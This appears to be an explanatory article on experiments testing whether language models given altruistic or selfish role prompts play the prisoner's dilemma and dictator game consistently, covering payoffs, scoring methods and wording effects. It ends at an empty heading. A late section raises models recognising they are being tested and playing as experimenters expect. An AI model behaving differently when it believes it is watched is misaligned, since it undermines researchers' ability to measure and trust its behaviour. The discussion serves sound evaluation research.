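# Testing whether language models turn descriptions of altruism and selfishness into consistent behaviour in social dilemmas

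## The games, the descriptions and the behaviour each description implies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will take on a character if a user describes one. Economists and psychologists use simple money games to test whether the model then makes the choices that character would make or only talks like it. In one test, the experimenter tells a model that it is a selfless philanthropist and has it play six rounds against a partner who always makes the selfish choice. In each round, the model can give up $3, and the partner then gains $4. If the model gives every time, it finishes with nothing and the partner with $42, whereas each finishes with $18 if the model never gives.

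Before researchers can score whether a model's play is faithful to its description, they have to state what play the description implies. That depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what people mean by words like "altruistic" and "selfish". For example, a model described as a philanthropist has clearly acted on the description if it keeps giving, but it may also have done so if it stops after the second round, since many generous people refuse to let others exploit them.

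### Role prompts

A *role prompt* is the sentence that tells the model who it is. A model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The role prompt comes at the start of that text, so it can influence every later choice, including the one in round six, after an account of the five earlier rounds has been added. This process doesn't guarantee that "selfless" in the prompt will lead to a generous move later. To play in character, the model must connect a description of a personality with dollar amounts that don't appear in it.

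Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, wrote fifteen role prompts for their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, three for each of five groups. The altruistic characters are a philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist. The selfish characters are a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician. The competitive characters are an equities trader, an athlete and an entrepreneur, and the cooperative characters are a helpful team player, a diplomatic negotiator and a community organizer. The control group receives "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" or no role. Using three prompts per group guards against a result that depends on one phrasing. The prompts deliberately omit the payoffs so that the same character can be used in any game.

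Phelps and Russell call each prompted character a simulacrum and hold that none is intrinsic to the model. In their view, even the familiar helpful assistant is a character that developers usually set up with text the user does not see. But developers also train chat models on human judgements of good and bad answers, and this training leaves habits that persist when the role prompt is blank. Phelps and Russell's design needs only the weaker claim that how a model plays under one role is a poor guide to how it plays under another, so an experimenter has to vary the role and compare.

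### The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game

In a *social dilemma* each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. The *prisoner's dilemma* is the two-player textbook case. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Phelps and Russell used, in dollars and with the player's own payoff first, the outcomes are:

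| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Player defects | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 7, for defecting on a cooperator), the reward (R = 5, for mutual cooperation), the punishment (P = 3, for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0, for cooperating with a defector). They meet the two conditions for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first is T > R > P > S. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the partner does ($7 rather than $5, or $3 rather than $0), yet two defectors get only $3 each, while two cooperators get $5 each. The second is 2R > T + S, here 10 > 7. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of only $3.50 a round.

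In these experiments, the model is told that it is taking part in a study of investment choices and that its partner is another person waiting in the next room. For six rounds, both choose between two projects labelled with colours or numbers, and the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not appear. The model is also told that the object is to earn as much money as possible, and that it should decide in keeping with its role. Those two instructions agree for the shrewd businessperson but may conflict for the philanthropist.

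In the *dictator game*, only one player has a choice. That player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give the recipient, who has to accept. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical version for language models, in which the model holds €10, the recipient holds nothing, and the model states how much it will transfer. Since the recipient cannot respond, the dictator cannot give in the hope of being repaid later. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reports that people in experiments give around 20% of the money on average. Strictly, the game is not a social dilemma, though Phelps and Russell class it as one. A gift moves money without creating any, and that difference matters when a researcher compares a model's behaviour across the two games.

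### What a weight on the other's payoff implies

The simplest way to make "altruistic" precise is to write down a utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the player wants them:

*u* = own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff

A player with *a* = 0 is indifferent to the partner's earnings. A player with *a* = 1 values the partner's dollar as much as their own, and a player with a negative *a* would pay to reduce the partner's earnings.

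If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 + 5*a* and defecting is worth 7, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 7*a* and defecting is worth 3 + 3*a*, so cooperating is better only when *a* exceeds 0.75. Each threshold is the amount the player gives up per dollar the partner gains. Cooperating with a cooperator costs the player $2 and brings the partner $5, or 40 cents per dollar. Cooperating with a defector costs $3 and brings $4, or 75 cents per dollar.

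A strong altruist, with *a* above 0.75, cooperates whatever the partner does. A moderate altruist, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.75, cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. A player with *a* below 0.4 defects in a single round. A pure competitor, with *a* = −1, cares only about the lead over the partner. Defecting turns a tie into a lead of 7 if the partner cooperates, and a deficit of 7 into a tie if the partner defects.

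The moderate altruist cooperates with cooperators and not with defectors because it gives up less of its own payoff by being generous to a cooperator. Its formula takes no account of what the partner deserves. An observer who sees a model play this way therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its play fits a rule of reciprocity or a moderate, indiscriminate kindness.

Both players choose before they see the other's move, so each has to guess what the other will do. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, the threshold becomes (3 − *p*)/(4 + *p*), which falls from 0.75 when *p* is 0 to 0.4 when *p* is 1. At even odds it is about 0.56. A player with *a* = 0.6 will cooperate if the chance of a cooperative partner seems better than three in eight. Two equally altruistic players can therefore make different first moves because one is more trusting.

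Real people do not seem to carry a single fixed weight. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, let the weight depend on who is doing better:

*u* = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff

Here *w* is ρ (rho) when the player is ahead and σ (sigma) when the player is behind; the earlier *a* equals *w*/(1 − *w*). In the prisoner's dilemma, the player's choice against a cooperator depends only on ρ, and the choice against a defector depends only on σ. Defecting on a cooperator puts the player ahead, 7 to 0, and is worth 7(1 − ρ), against 5 for mutual cooperation, so the player cooperates if ρ exceeds 2/7, about 0.29. Cooperating with a defector puts the player behind, 0 to 7, and is worth 7σ, against 3 for mutual defection, so the player cooperates only if σ exceeds 3/7, about 0.43.

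Several types of player studied in economics correspond to ranges of these two weights. Competitive players have negative weights in both positions and defect whether their partner cooperates or defects. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) presents the best-known model of a player who dislikes unequal outcomes. This player has a positive weight when ahead (ρ in Charness and Rabin's notation) and a negative weight when behind (σ), so they may well cooperate with a cooperator but will never cooperate with a defector. Players with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences put a positive weight on their partner in both positions, and a larger one when ahead.

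Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games, in which 467 people made 1,697 decisions. They estimated the weights from the choices of the player who decided last or alone in the two-player games. Their subjects put great weight on the other player's payoff when they were ahead and a weight near zero when they were behind, even if the other player had done nothing wrong. Applying those estimates to this dilemma is an extrapolation, but they suggest clearly enough that people like these would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so the philanthropist who gives a defector $42 would be unusual.

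The same formula shows that a model can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and give nothing in the dictator game without dropping its character. In the dictator game, passing over one dollar changes the player's utility by 2*w* − 1, so giving makes sense only when *w* is above one half. A player with one fixed weight gives all or nothing, and an equal split requires ρ above one half and σ below it. A player with ρ = 0.4 keeps every cent in the dictator game but cooperates with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, because giving up $2 there gives the partner $5 rather than $2.

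### From one round to six

When the game repeats, a player's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, so we need to predict a *policy*, a rule that gives the player's action for every possible history of the game. Each round can end in four ways, so six rounds contain 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 points at which the player might have to choose. A role prompt of twenty-odd words does not specify each of these choices separately, but at best indicates a simple rule that determines them all.

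The most famous of these rules is *tit for tat*, which opens with a set move, usually cooperation, and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised it around 1980 with two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won both. It is a form of *conditional cooperation*, which means cooperating with others only if they cooperate too. A harsher form is the grim trigger, which Lu and colleagues list among the strategies that people use. It cooperates until the partner first defects, then never cooperates again.

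Repeating the game changes the behaviour that selfishness implies. Consider a player who cares only about money and plays six rounds against a tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation. Always defecting earns $22, with $7 in the first round and $3 in each of the other five. Always cooperating earns $30. Cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last, when the partner has no later round in which to respond, earns $32 (25 + 7), more than any other sequence. It is therefore wrong to equate "selfish" with "always defects" here, because always defecting earns $10 less than the best sequence.

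A well-known argument, however, concludes that two selfish players will defect in every round. Defecting in the last round has no later consequences, so both will defect then. Since both can foresee this, cooperating in round five cannot change what happens in round six, so they defect in round five as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The argument is valid when each player is selfish, reasons perfectly and knows the same of the other. It does not hold against a *scripted partner*, an opponent whose moves follow a rule fixed by the experimenter, if that rule is tit for tat, because the partner will still cooperate in round six if the player cooperated in round five. The argument also needs a known final round. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, a selfish player with these payoffs does best against tit for tat by cooperating every time, because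 getting 5 in each round is then worth at least as much as getting 7 once and 3 from then on.

The competitor's choice is also less clear in the repeated game than in a single round. Against a tit-for-tat partner that opens with cooperation, a player who always defects finishes $7 ahead, and so does one who cooperates until defecting in the last round. A pure competitor (*a* = −1) is therefore indifferent between the two. A milder competitor, who also values money, does better with the second: at *a* = −0.5, constant defection is worth 22 − 7.5 = 14.5 and last-round defection 32 − 12.5 = 19.5. Always defecting is the safe choice for a pure competitor who knows nothing about the partner, but a mistake for a competitor who can recognise tit for tat and values money at all.

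### Expected play against four partners

Phelps and Russell pair their characters with four scripted partners: one always cooperates, one always defects, and two play tit for tat, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection. The table shows the cooperation frequency (the share of the six rounds in which the player cooperates) for four policies, with the player's total earnings in brackets. "Selfish best reply" is the play that earns the most when the player already knows the partner's rule.

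| Player's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Tit for tat, opens with cooperation | Tit for tat, opens with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 ($30) | 1 ($0) | 1 ($30) | 1 ($25) |
| Always defect | 0 ($42) | 0 ($18) | 0 ($22) | 0 ($18) |
| Tit for tat, opening with cooperation | 1 ($30) | 0.17 ($15) | 1 ($30) | 0.5 ($21) |
| Selfish best reply | 0 ($42) | 0 ($18) | 0.83 ($32) | 0.83 ($27) |

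The tit-for-tat player cooperates with the constant defector only in the first round, which is one round in six. The frequency of 0.5 in the last column arises because the player and the partner copy each other's previous move, but the player starts by cooperating and the partner by defecting. They then alternate until the game ends, and each earns $21 instead of $30. A selfish player who knows the partner's rule avoids this by cooperating in the first round despite the loss, continuing to cooperate through the fifth and defecting in the sixth. Only the last column distinguishes tit for tat from the grim trigger, which would cooperate there only in the first round, for a frequency of 0.17.

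A selfish player treats the first and third partners in opposite ways, exploiting one and mostly cooperating with the other. But the two partners behave identically until the player defects. Phelps and Russell tell the model each round what its partner chose, but not what rule the partner follows, so a selfish player has to test the partner, which costs money. It can defect in round one, cooperate in round two and watch the response. Against tit for tat, this test, followed by cooperation until a final defection, earns $29 instead of $32 and lowers the cooperation frequency to 0.67. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the player can exploit it from round three onwards and earn $40 of a possible $42. The constant defector and the tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection are just as hard to tell apart, and testing them requires cooperating, at a certain loss of $3 in that round.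 The bottom row of the table is therefore a benchmark for a selfish player who knows the partner's rule, and the results of a sensible selfish player who doesn't know it could differ considerably from those numbers.

Averaging over the partners loses most of this information. The selfish best reply has an average cooperation rate of 0.42 across the four columns, the same as a player who ignores the partner and cooperates in five rounds out of twelve.

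### Where the words leave the policy open

Phelps and Russell decided what behaviour each description implied before looking at the results. They expected altruistic characters to cooperate even with a partner who exploits them, cooperative ones to play roughly tit for tat, competitive ones to always defect, and selfish ones to cooperate now and then to win trust and abuse it later. These readings are reasonable, but each description has at least one other defensible reading.

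The altruist's description leaves open whether they should keep cooperating with a partner who defects. The first version of the study, *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023), hypothesised that altruistic characters would cooperate more with an unconditional cooperator than with a defector. By 2024 the hypothesis was that they would cooperate at a high rate with any partner, although the role prompts had not changed. In terms of the weight *a*, the earlier hypothesis describes a moderate altruist and the later one a strong altruist. "Selfless philanthropist" could mean either, though "selfless" suggests a strong one. People tend to behave more like the moderate altruist. Charness and Rabin found that their subjects stopped making sacrifices for people who were themselves unwilling to sacrifice for fairness, a pattern they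 named concern withdrawal. Fehr and Charness add that neither fixed goodwill nor fixed spite can explain how people play across the standard experiments, because the same individuals pay to raise another's payoff in one game and pay to lower it in the next. An altruist with a constant weight is therefore a useful benchmark, but does not describe generous people well.

The descriptions also leave unclear who the altruism is meant to benefit. The social worker supports the vulnerable, and the environmentalist protects the planet for future generations. Neither description mentions an investment partner who already has money. A philanthropist told to earn as much as possible could defect against a greedy partner, reasoning that the money gained could go to charity. The formula rests on the assumption that the altruism is meant to benefit the partner.

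"Cooperative" can similarly imply two different policies. One role prompt describes a person who "always seeks the best outcome for all parties involved". Taken literally, this person maximises the total payoff and so cooperates unconditionally, because even against a defector the total is 7 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. Tit for tat follows from the ordinary sense of the word, in which cooperation is something two people do together.

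How a "selfish" player behaves depends on how far ahead the player looks. Someone who considers only the current round defects every time, while someone who considers all six cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner until the last round. The strategist who is "carefully navigating each situation" sounds like the second kind. Phelps and Russell's general conjecture is that selfish characters cooperate in order to exploit, but the hypothesis they tested statistically predicts that these characters cooperate as little as possible with every partner, and less than even the competitive group. A model in the strategist's role that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner for five rounds and defects in the sixth earns the most that the game allows, with a cooperation frequency of 0.83. This behaviour fits the conjecture perfectly but counts as a failure to be selfish under the hypothesis.

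## How a test is built and scored

In a six-round game, the experimenter must infer the player's policy from only six choices. Some of those choices may reflect details unrelated to the role, such as which option comes first in the prompt. Most precautions in a good design exist because an experimenter changed one of these details and got a different result.

### From role prompt to data

The experimenter first writes several role prompts for each disposition, without mentioning payoffs or moves. The test examines how the model translates a character into the terms of the game, and a prompt like "you care only about your own payoff" would already supply that translation.

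The design also needs neutral prompts, because a model may behave as a description implies even without it. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) gave no role to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against partners who cooperated at random with a set probability. Llama 3 cooperated in nearly every round with a partner who always cooperated. A philanthropist prompt tested on Llama 3 with only that partner would therefore seem to work even if it had no effect.

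The model then reads the rules and plays against scripted partners. Playing against only a few partners reveals just part of the model's policy, so some later studies use many more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists thirteen, including one that chooses at random and a generous tit for tat that forgives a tenth of defections. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "prober", which opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate and then plays tit for tat if the other player does not retaliate. This opening directly tests whether an altruistic character forgives a single unprovoked defection.

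After each round, a program searches the model's reply for the chosen option and adds both players' moves to the prompt. The experimenter repeats each game because the model's choices are partly random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Running one prompt a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how the model plays under that wording, but very little information about how it plays under another. The statistical analysis should therefore treat games with the same wording as related observations. Phelps and Russell do this by giving each of their 450 combinations of role and incidental wording its own baseline.

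### Four meanings of "consistent"

Researchers who say a model acts consistently with its role may mean that its average behaviour fits the role, that it responds correctly to its partner, that it plays the same way each time, or that its behaviour holds when the wording or game changes. A model can meet only one of these standards.

Cooperation frequency measures the average. A model passes if altruistic prompts produce more cooperation than neutral ones, and selfish prompts produce less.

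The partner effect is a player's cooperation frequency with a partner who always cooperates minus its frequency with one who always defects. Over six rounds, tit for tat scores 0.83. An unconditional altruist and a selfish player who defects on both partners both score 0, so the average cooperation frequency is needed to tell them apart. The partner effect also compares only the two extremes, so it can miss differences in how players respond to partners in between. In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama 2 and Llama 3 both cooperated far more with the friendliest partners than with the most hostile. But Llama 2 switched to cooperating when the partner cooperated in roughly 60 to 70% of rounds, while Llama 3 stayed below 30% cooperation until it met a partner who never defected.

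Experimenters measure stability over repeated play by the variance in cooperation frequency between runs. Suppose a model cooperates half the time on average over many six-round games. If it cooperates throughout half of the games and defects throughout the others, the variance is 0.25, and the model is in effect playing two characters under one role prompt. If it chooses independently at random in each round, the variance is about 0.04 (0.25 divided by 6), and if it cooperates in exactly three rounds of every game, the variance is zero. This variance doesn't detect drift that is the same in every run, so the experimenter also has to look at cooperation round by round.

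To test whether behaviour is stable across wordings, an experimenter can compare the player's whole policy under each one. The policy can be summarised as the probability that the player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. These four probabilities should stay the same if the payoffs do. The same character may have to act differently when the payoffs change. For example, a selfish player should defect in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperate in a game where cooperating always earns more. A one-shot game such as the dictator game has no last round, so the experimenter can instead check whether a single weight on the partner's payoff fits the choices in the two games being compared.

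### Two players who cooperate half the time

Suppose two players each face a partner who follows a fixed list of moves. One player uses tit for tat, and the other alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever the partner does.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D |
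| Alternator | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |

Both cooperate in four rounds of eight. With Phelps and Russell's payoffs, both also earn $30, because each reaches every one of the four outcomes exactly twice. Neither cooperation frequency nor earnings can distinguish them, but their reactions to the last round can:

| Outcome of the last round | Tit for tat cooperates next | Alternator cooperates next |
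|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Always | Never |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | Never | Never |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | Always | Always |
| Both defected | Never | Always |

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) defines a "memory-1" strategy by these four probabilities. A language model's probabilities usually fall strictly between 0 and 1, so its policy is probabilistic, like the strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025). *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) keeps only two probabilities, *p* for cooperating after the partner cooperates and *q* for cooperating after the partner defects. Their difference, *p* − *q*, measures reciprocity. It is 1 for tit for tat and 0 for strategies that ignore the partner, such as always cooperating, always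 defecting or tossing a coin.

Estimating four probabilities requires a lot of data. The eight rounds above contain only seven transitions from one round to the next, so each entry in the table is based on one or two moves. Some partners also never produce the necessary outcomes. For example, a model paired with a partner who always cooperates never has to react to a defection. An experimenter therefore needs varied partners and many repeats.

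*Strategy estimation* starts with a list of candidate policies and finds the one that would most probably have produced the observed moves. Each candidate predicts a move in every round, and the method allows for occasional errors. If players err in 10% of rounds, the tit-for-tat rule produces the whole eight-round tit-for-tat record with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The alternating rule predicts only four of those eight moves, so its probability is 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00007. Tit for tat is therefore 6,561 times as likely as the alternating rule to have produced the record, but only 81 times as likely as the grim trigger, which predicts six of the moves. With many players, the method estimates the error rate and the share of players who follow each candidate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applied it to people who faced an AI opponent, and estimated that 55.6% of those who could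 exchange messages before the game played the grim trigger. That share was 43.2 percentage points lower when messages were possible throughout the game.

Strategy estimation can only choose from a list of candidate strategies. Fontana and colleagues' list has eight types of strategy, not including the alternating rule. With a 10% error rate, the best match on that list for the alternator's record would be a strategy that picks each move by coin toss, even though the alternator's every move is predictable. *Playing Against the Machine* partly guards against a poor list by trying several lists and keeping the one that fits best after a penalty for extra candidates.

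The labels can also depend on very few moves. Fontana and colleagues found that the grim trigger best described Llama 3 with every partner, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 switched from the grim trigger to always cooperating once the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time. Against a partner who defects half the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the remaining 98, so only those first two rounds distinguish it from a player who always defects.

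### Wording, labels and order

In *Homo-Silicus*, the economists Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) showed why one prompt is not enough. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro each play as 400 simulated Japanese students. Each student played three one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with endowments of 100, 200 and 400 yen, and could keep the money or send it to another player, who would receive double. Another 400 simulated students per model played the same game with slightly more abstract wording, in which the moves were labelled strategies A and B.

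GPT-4 cooperated in 7 to 9% of games under the original wording and in none of nearly 1,200 games under the new wording. GPT-3.5's cooperation at the highest stake fell from 64% to 47%, and Gemini's rates changed by less than five percentage points. Polachek and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is highly sensitive to wording, though they may overstate this. They report a rate of 79.78% for its middle stake under the new wording, but their counts, 217 of 372, give 58%. The drop at the highest stake is still large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a role prompt.

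The order of the games affected cooperation more than the stakes did. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whatever the amounts. People in the original Japanese experiment cooperated less as the stakes rose, so a researcher who showed the models only rising stakes would have found the same pattern and wrongly concluded that they react to money as people do.

An experimenter can also mistake a model's copying from the prompt for a motive. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, checked for this before running dictator games on four early OpenAI models. In a task with no other player, they offered the model tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells its service. To get the most tokens, the model had to write the largest number on offer under one wording and zero under the other. The model text-babbage-001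 got the most it could in 358 of 978 valid trials under the first wording and in 5 of 981 under the second. It looked moderately self-interested only when repeating the largest number earned the most tokens. The strongest model, text-davinci-003, succeeded in 856 of 989 trials under the first wording and 972 of 991 under the second.

That baseline matters for the dictator game because a gift is only a sacrifice if the player would otherwise have kept the money. Text-davinci-003 gave a median of 30% of its tokens to others. It gave 32 to 36% to other AI models, 22% to the human experimenter and 24% to a charity. The weakest model, text-ada-001, gave exactly one token in 95% of its choices. One token was the smallest gift mentioned in the prompt, so copying from the prompt explains this result at least as well as selfishness does.

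More recent tests suggest that stating the payoffs changes how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) took realistic stories with a game hidden in them and added explicit numbers, shuffled the options or removed the story. When the numbers were visible, models moved towards self-interested play. Nearly every role-prompt experiment states the payoffs, so these experiments may underestimate how cooperative the same models would be in ordinary conversation. In the benchmark's coordination game, two players must pick the same option without communicating. Random choice would succeed half the time, but the models succeeded 85% of the time, apparently by settling on whichever option stood out. Models could also choose an option in a prisoner's dilemma because it stands out, so Phelps and Russell vary the labels and their order.

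Some behaviour stays much the same when a game is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which group members decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Llama-3.3-70B was still highly cooperative when the game was described as a community project. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to free-ride.

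Rewording a game can also change what it tests, even when the payoffs stay the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma with a moralised version in which the choices are to cooperate fairly or to exploit the other person "for personal gain". With that label, a model in a selfish role no longer has to work out from the payoffs which option suits its character. A difference in behaviour between the two versions could therefore mean that the model's policy is unstable, or that the model could interpret the role in both versions but could not connect it to the payoffs without the label.

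### Story context and the structure of the game

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tried to measure how much the story around a game affects a model's choices, compared with the payoffs. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 five stories: a meeting of rival chief executives, a summit between two nations, talks between industry leaders on environmental rules, a conversation between teammates competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. They paired each story with each of four games and ran all 20 combinations 300 times, for 6,000 one-shot choices per model.

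The games use the same four payoffs in different places:

| Game | Both cooperate | Player defects on a cooperator | Both defect | Player cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's delight, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so selfish and altruistic players should both cooperate. This makes the game a useful control, because simple self-interest cannot explain why a model defects in it.

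GPT-3.5 tended to defect in all four games, and the story influenced it more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs. It mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two, except in the chat between friends, where it always cooperated. LLaMA-2 fell between them. The friends story influenced it most, but in the business, team and diplomacy stories its rate of cooperation also differed from game to game.

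Lorè and Heydari take GPT-4's pattern of choices as a sign that it sorts games into two crude groups and misses the finer differences, but the choices could also be sound selfish play. In both the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, a selfish player's best move depends on whether the partner's chance of cooperating is above one in six. A selfish player who thinks it is should defect in snowdrift and cooperate in the stag hunt, as GPT-4 generally did.

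The effect of friendship may come from the goals stated in the prompts. The business prompt instructs the model to seek the largest profit for its firm, while the friends prompt instructs it to make the choice that most benefits the friendship and fits the player's values, so the points measure different things in the two stories. A model that cooperates with its friend may be ignoring the payoffs, as Lorè and Heydari suggest, or it may be pursuing the goal in its prompt. To isolate the effect of the story, an experimenter would have to keep the stated goal the same and change only who the partner is.

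### Comprehension and unusable answers

When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-3.5 to explain a defection in the prisoner's delight, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3. A scorer who saw only the choice might have called it spiteful. Experimenters can catch such errors by asking the model factual questions about the game, since these have the same correct answers whatever role the model is given.

Fontana and colleagues asked the models about the rules (the highest payoff in a round, for example), the history (what a player did in round five) and the current state (a player's total points). They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games and used the results to improve the prompt. Llama 2 did badly on totals when it had to add them up itself, but answered almost perfectly once the prompt supplied them. With the final prompt, the three models answered most types of question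 with 80 to 100% accuracy. A model that can retrieve a fact when asked may still fail to use it when choosing a move.

The length of the history in the prompt can also distort play. Against a partner that always defects, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole history, its cooperation soon began to rise again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. This apparent forgiveness could therefore be a failure to use a long record.

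Fontana and colleagues chose ten rounds partly because this produced constant defection, which they considered the only logical response to such a partner. That is reasonable for a model told to earn as many points as possible, but it would be a mistake in a test of role prompts. A devoted altruist might keep cooperating, and the experimenter would have removed that behaviour before the test began. Comprehension questions do not carry the risk of removing the behaviour being tested.

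Some replies contain no usable choice. In Johnson and Obradovich's dictator games, this happened in 63% of trials with text-ada-001 and 0.14% with text-davinci-003. Researchers usually drop such replies, which is harmless only if they are equally common in every condition. They were not in Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma, where each of the five groups of roles should have produced 6,480 games. The model refused to play or gave an invalid answer in 4% of the cooperative group's games, 14% of the competitive group's and 15% of the control group's. If 14% of games are missing, the group's true average cooperation rate could lie anywhere within a range of 14 percentage points, depending on what the model would have done in them. A careful analysis would report results with the missing games counted first as full cooperation and then as full defection.

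### Games the model may already know

Language models train on many textbooks and articles that discuss the prisoner's dilemma, so a model could recall the textbook recommendation without working anything out from its role. A model can even mistake another game for the prisoner's dilemma. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its play in a stag hunt, it called the game a classic prisoner's dilemma, although it went on to cooperate. Their prompts may have encouraged this mistake, since they label the moves C and D, the usual abbreviations for cooperate and defect.

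Phelps and Russell's coloured and numbered projects avoid the familiar vocabulary but keep the familiar structure. *Framing the Game* (2025) goes further by generating its scenarios automatically, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact text before. It claims that this partly reduces the problem of memorised tests, though a model may still recognise the pattern of payoffs under a new story. A stricter check keeps the story and changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. Lorè and Heydari's prisoner's delight does this, and GPT-4 passed by cooperating every time.

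A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. Some prompts make this obvious. Phelps and Russell's prompt opens by describing a study of investment choices, and the standard version in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* names the game. The model could then play as it expects experimenters to want, which would make a role prompt look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. *GT-HarmBench* offers indirect evidence that such cues matter, since several models were more cooperative when the story contained no explicit game theory. Those models may not have noticed a test, though, because numbers alone may encourage a model to calculate.

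### Nothing at stake

Experimental economists pay their subjects because people can easily claim to be generous when generosity is free. A language model cannot spend the $5 it earns in a round, so one objection is that its choices show only what it says it would do with money.

*Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2022) tried to create real stakes for a language model in a trust game. In this game, a player can keep a sum or hand it to a partner, who receives three times as much and decides how much to return. The player was text-davinci-003 and the partner was Johnson. If the model wrote "B" to keep the sum, Johnson would buy a fixed number of tokens for use of its services. If it wrote "A" to hand the sum over, he would choose how many to buy, from none to three times that number. In the hypothetical version, the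 prompt stressed that nobody would buy anything. The sums ran from $5.30 to $16.20 in steps of ten cents, with one game for each sum.

The model trusted Johnson in 103 of 110 paid games and 26 of 110 hypothetical ones. Johnson and Obradovich then automated the procedure and matched the wording of the prompts more closely, and the gap shrank to 77 paid games against 45 hypothetical ones. To check that the model didn't simply tend to choose gambles or the letter A, they offered it the same choice with chance in place of a human partner. It took the certain option in all 220 paid trials.

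These results show that text-davinci-003 responded to being told that the stakes were real, not that it responded to the stakes themselves. The model receives only the prompt. Johnson bought the tokens afterwards, and because of purchase limits he was still buying them when the paper came out. If he had broken his promise, the model would have received the same text and made each choice with the same probability. The size of the sum also made no detectable difference. The comparison is therefore best understood as another experiment on wording, which fits the fall in the gap from 77 games to 32 once the wording was closer.

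For role prompts, the test does not depend on the model wanting anything. It measures whether the model can follow an instruction to be a philanthropist by working out what a philanthropist would do with these payoffs and this partner, and then doing it. Success would show that the model can play the character, but not that the model itself is altruistic. The objection that a model doesn't want the payoffs has more force against conclusions about default behaviour. A model's generosity with imaginary dollars under a neutral prompt may be a poor guide to what it would do with access to a user's bank account, where its instructions and surroundings would be different.

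## Repeated games with role prompts: the GPT-3.5 experiments

Some of the earliest tests of role prompts in a repeated game used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Phelps and Russell ran a small study in May 2023 and then a much larger one, published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Altruistic characters cooperated more than selfish ones in both. But in the first study selfish characters cooperated almost exclusively with partners who opened by defecting, while in the second they cooperated more with partners who opened by cooperating. Although OpenAI has long since replaced these models, the conflicting results still matter because both studies used the same altruistic and selfish role prompts, payoffs and four scripted partners.

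### The first experiment

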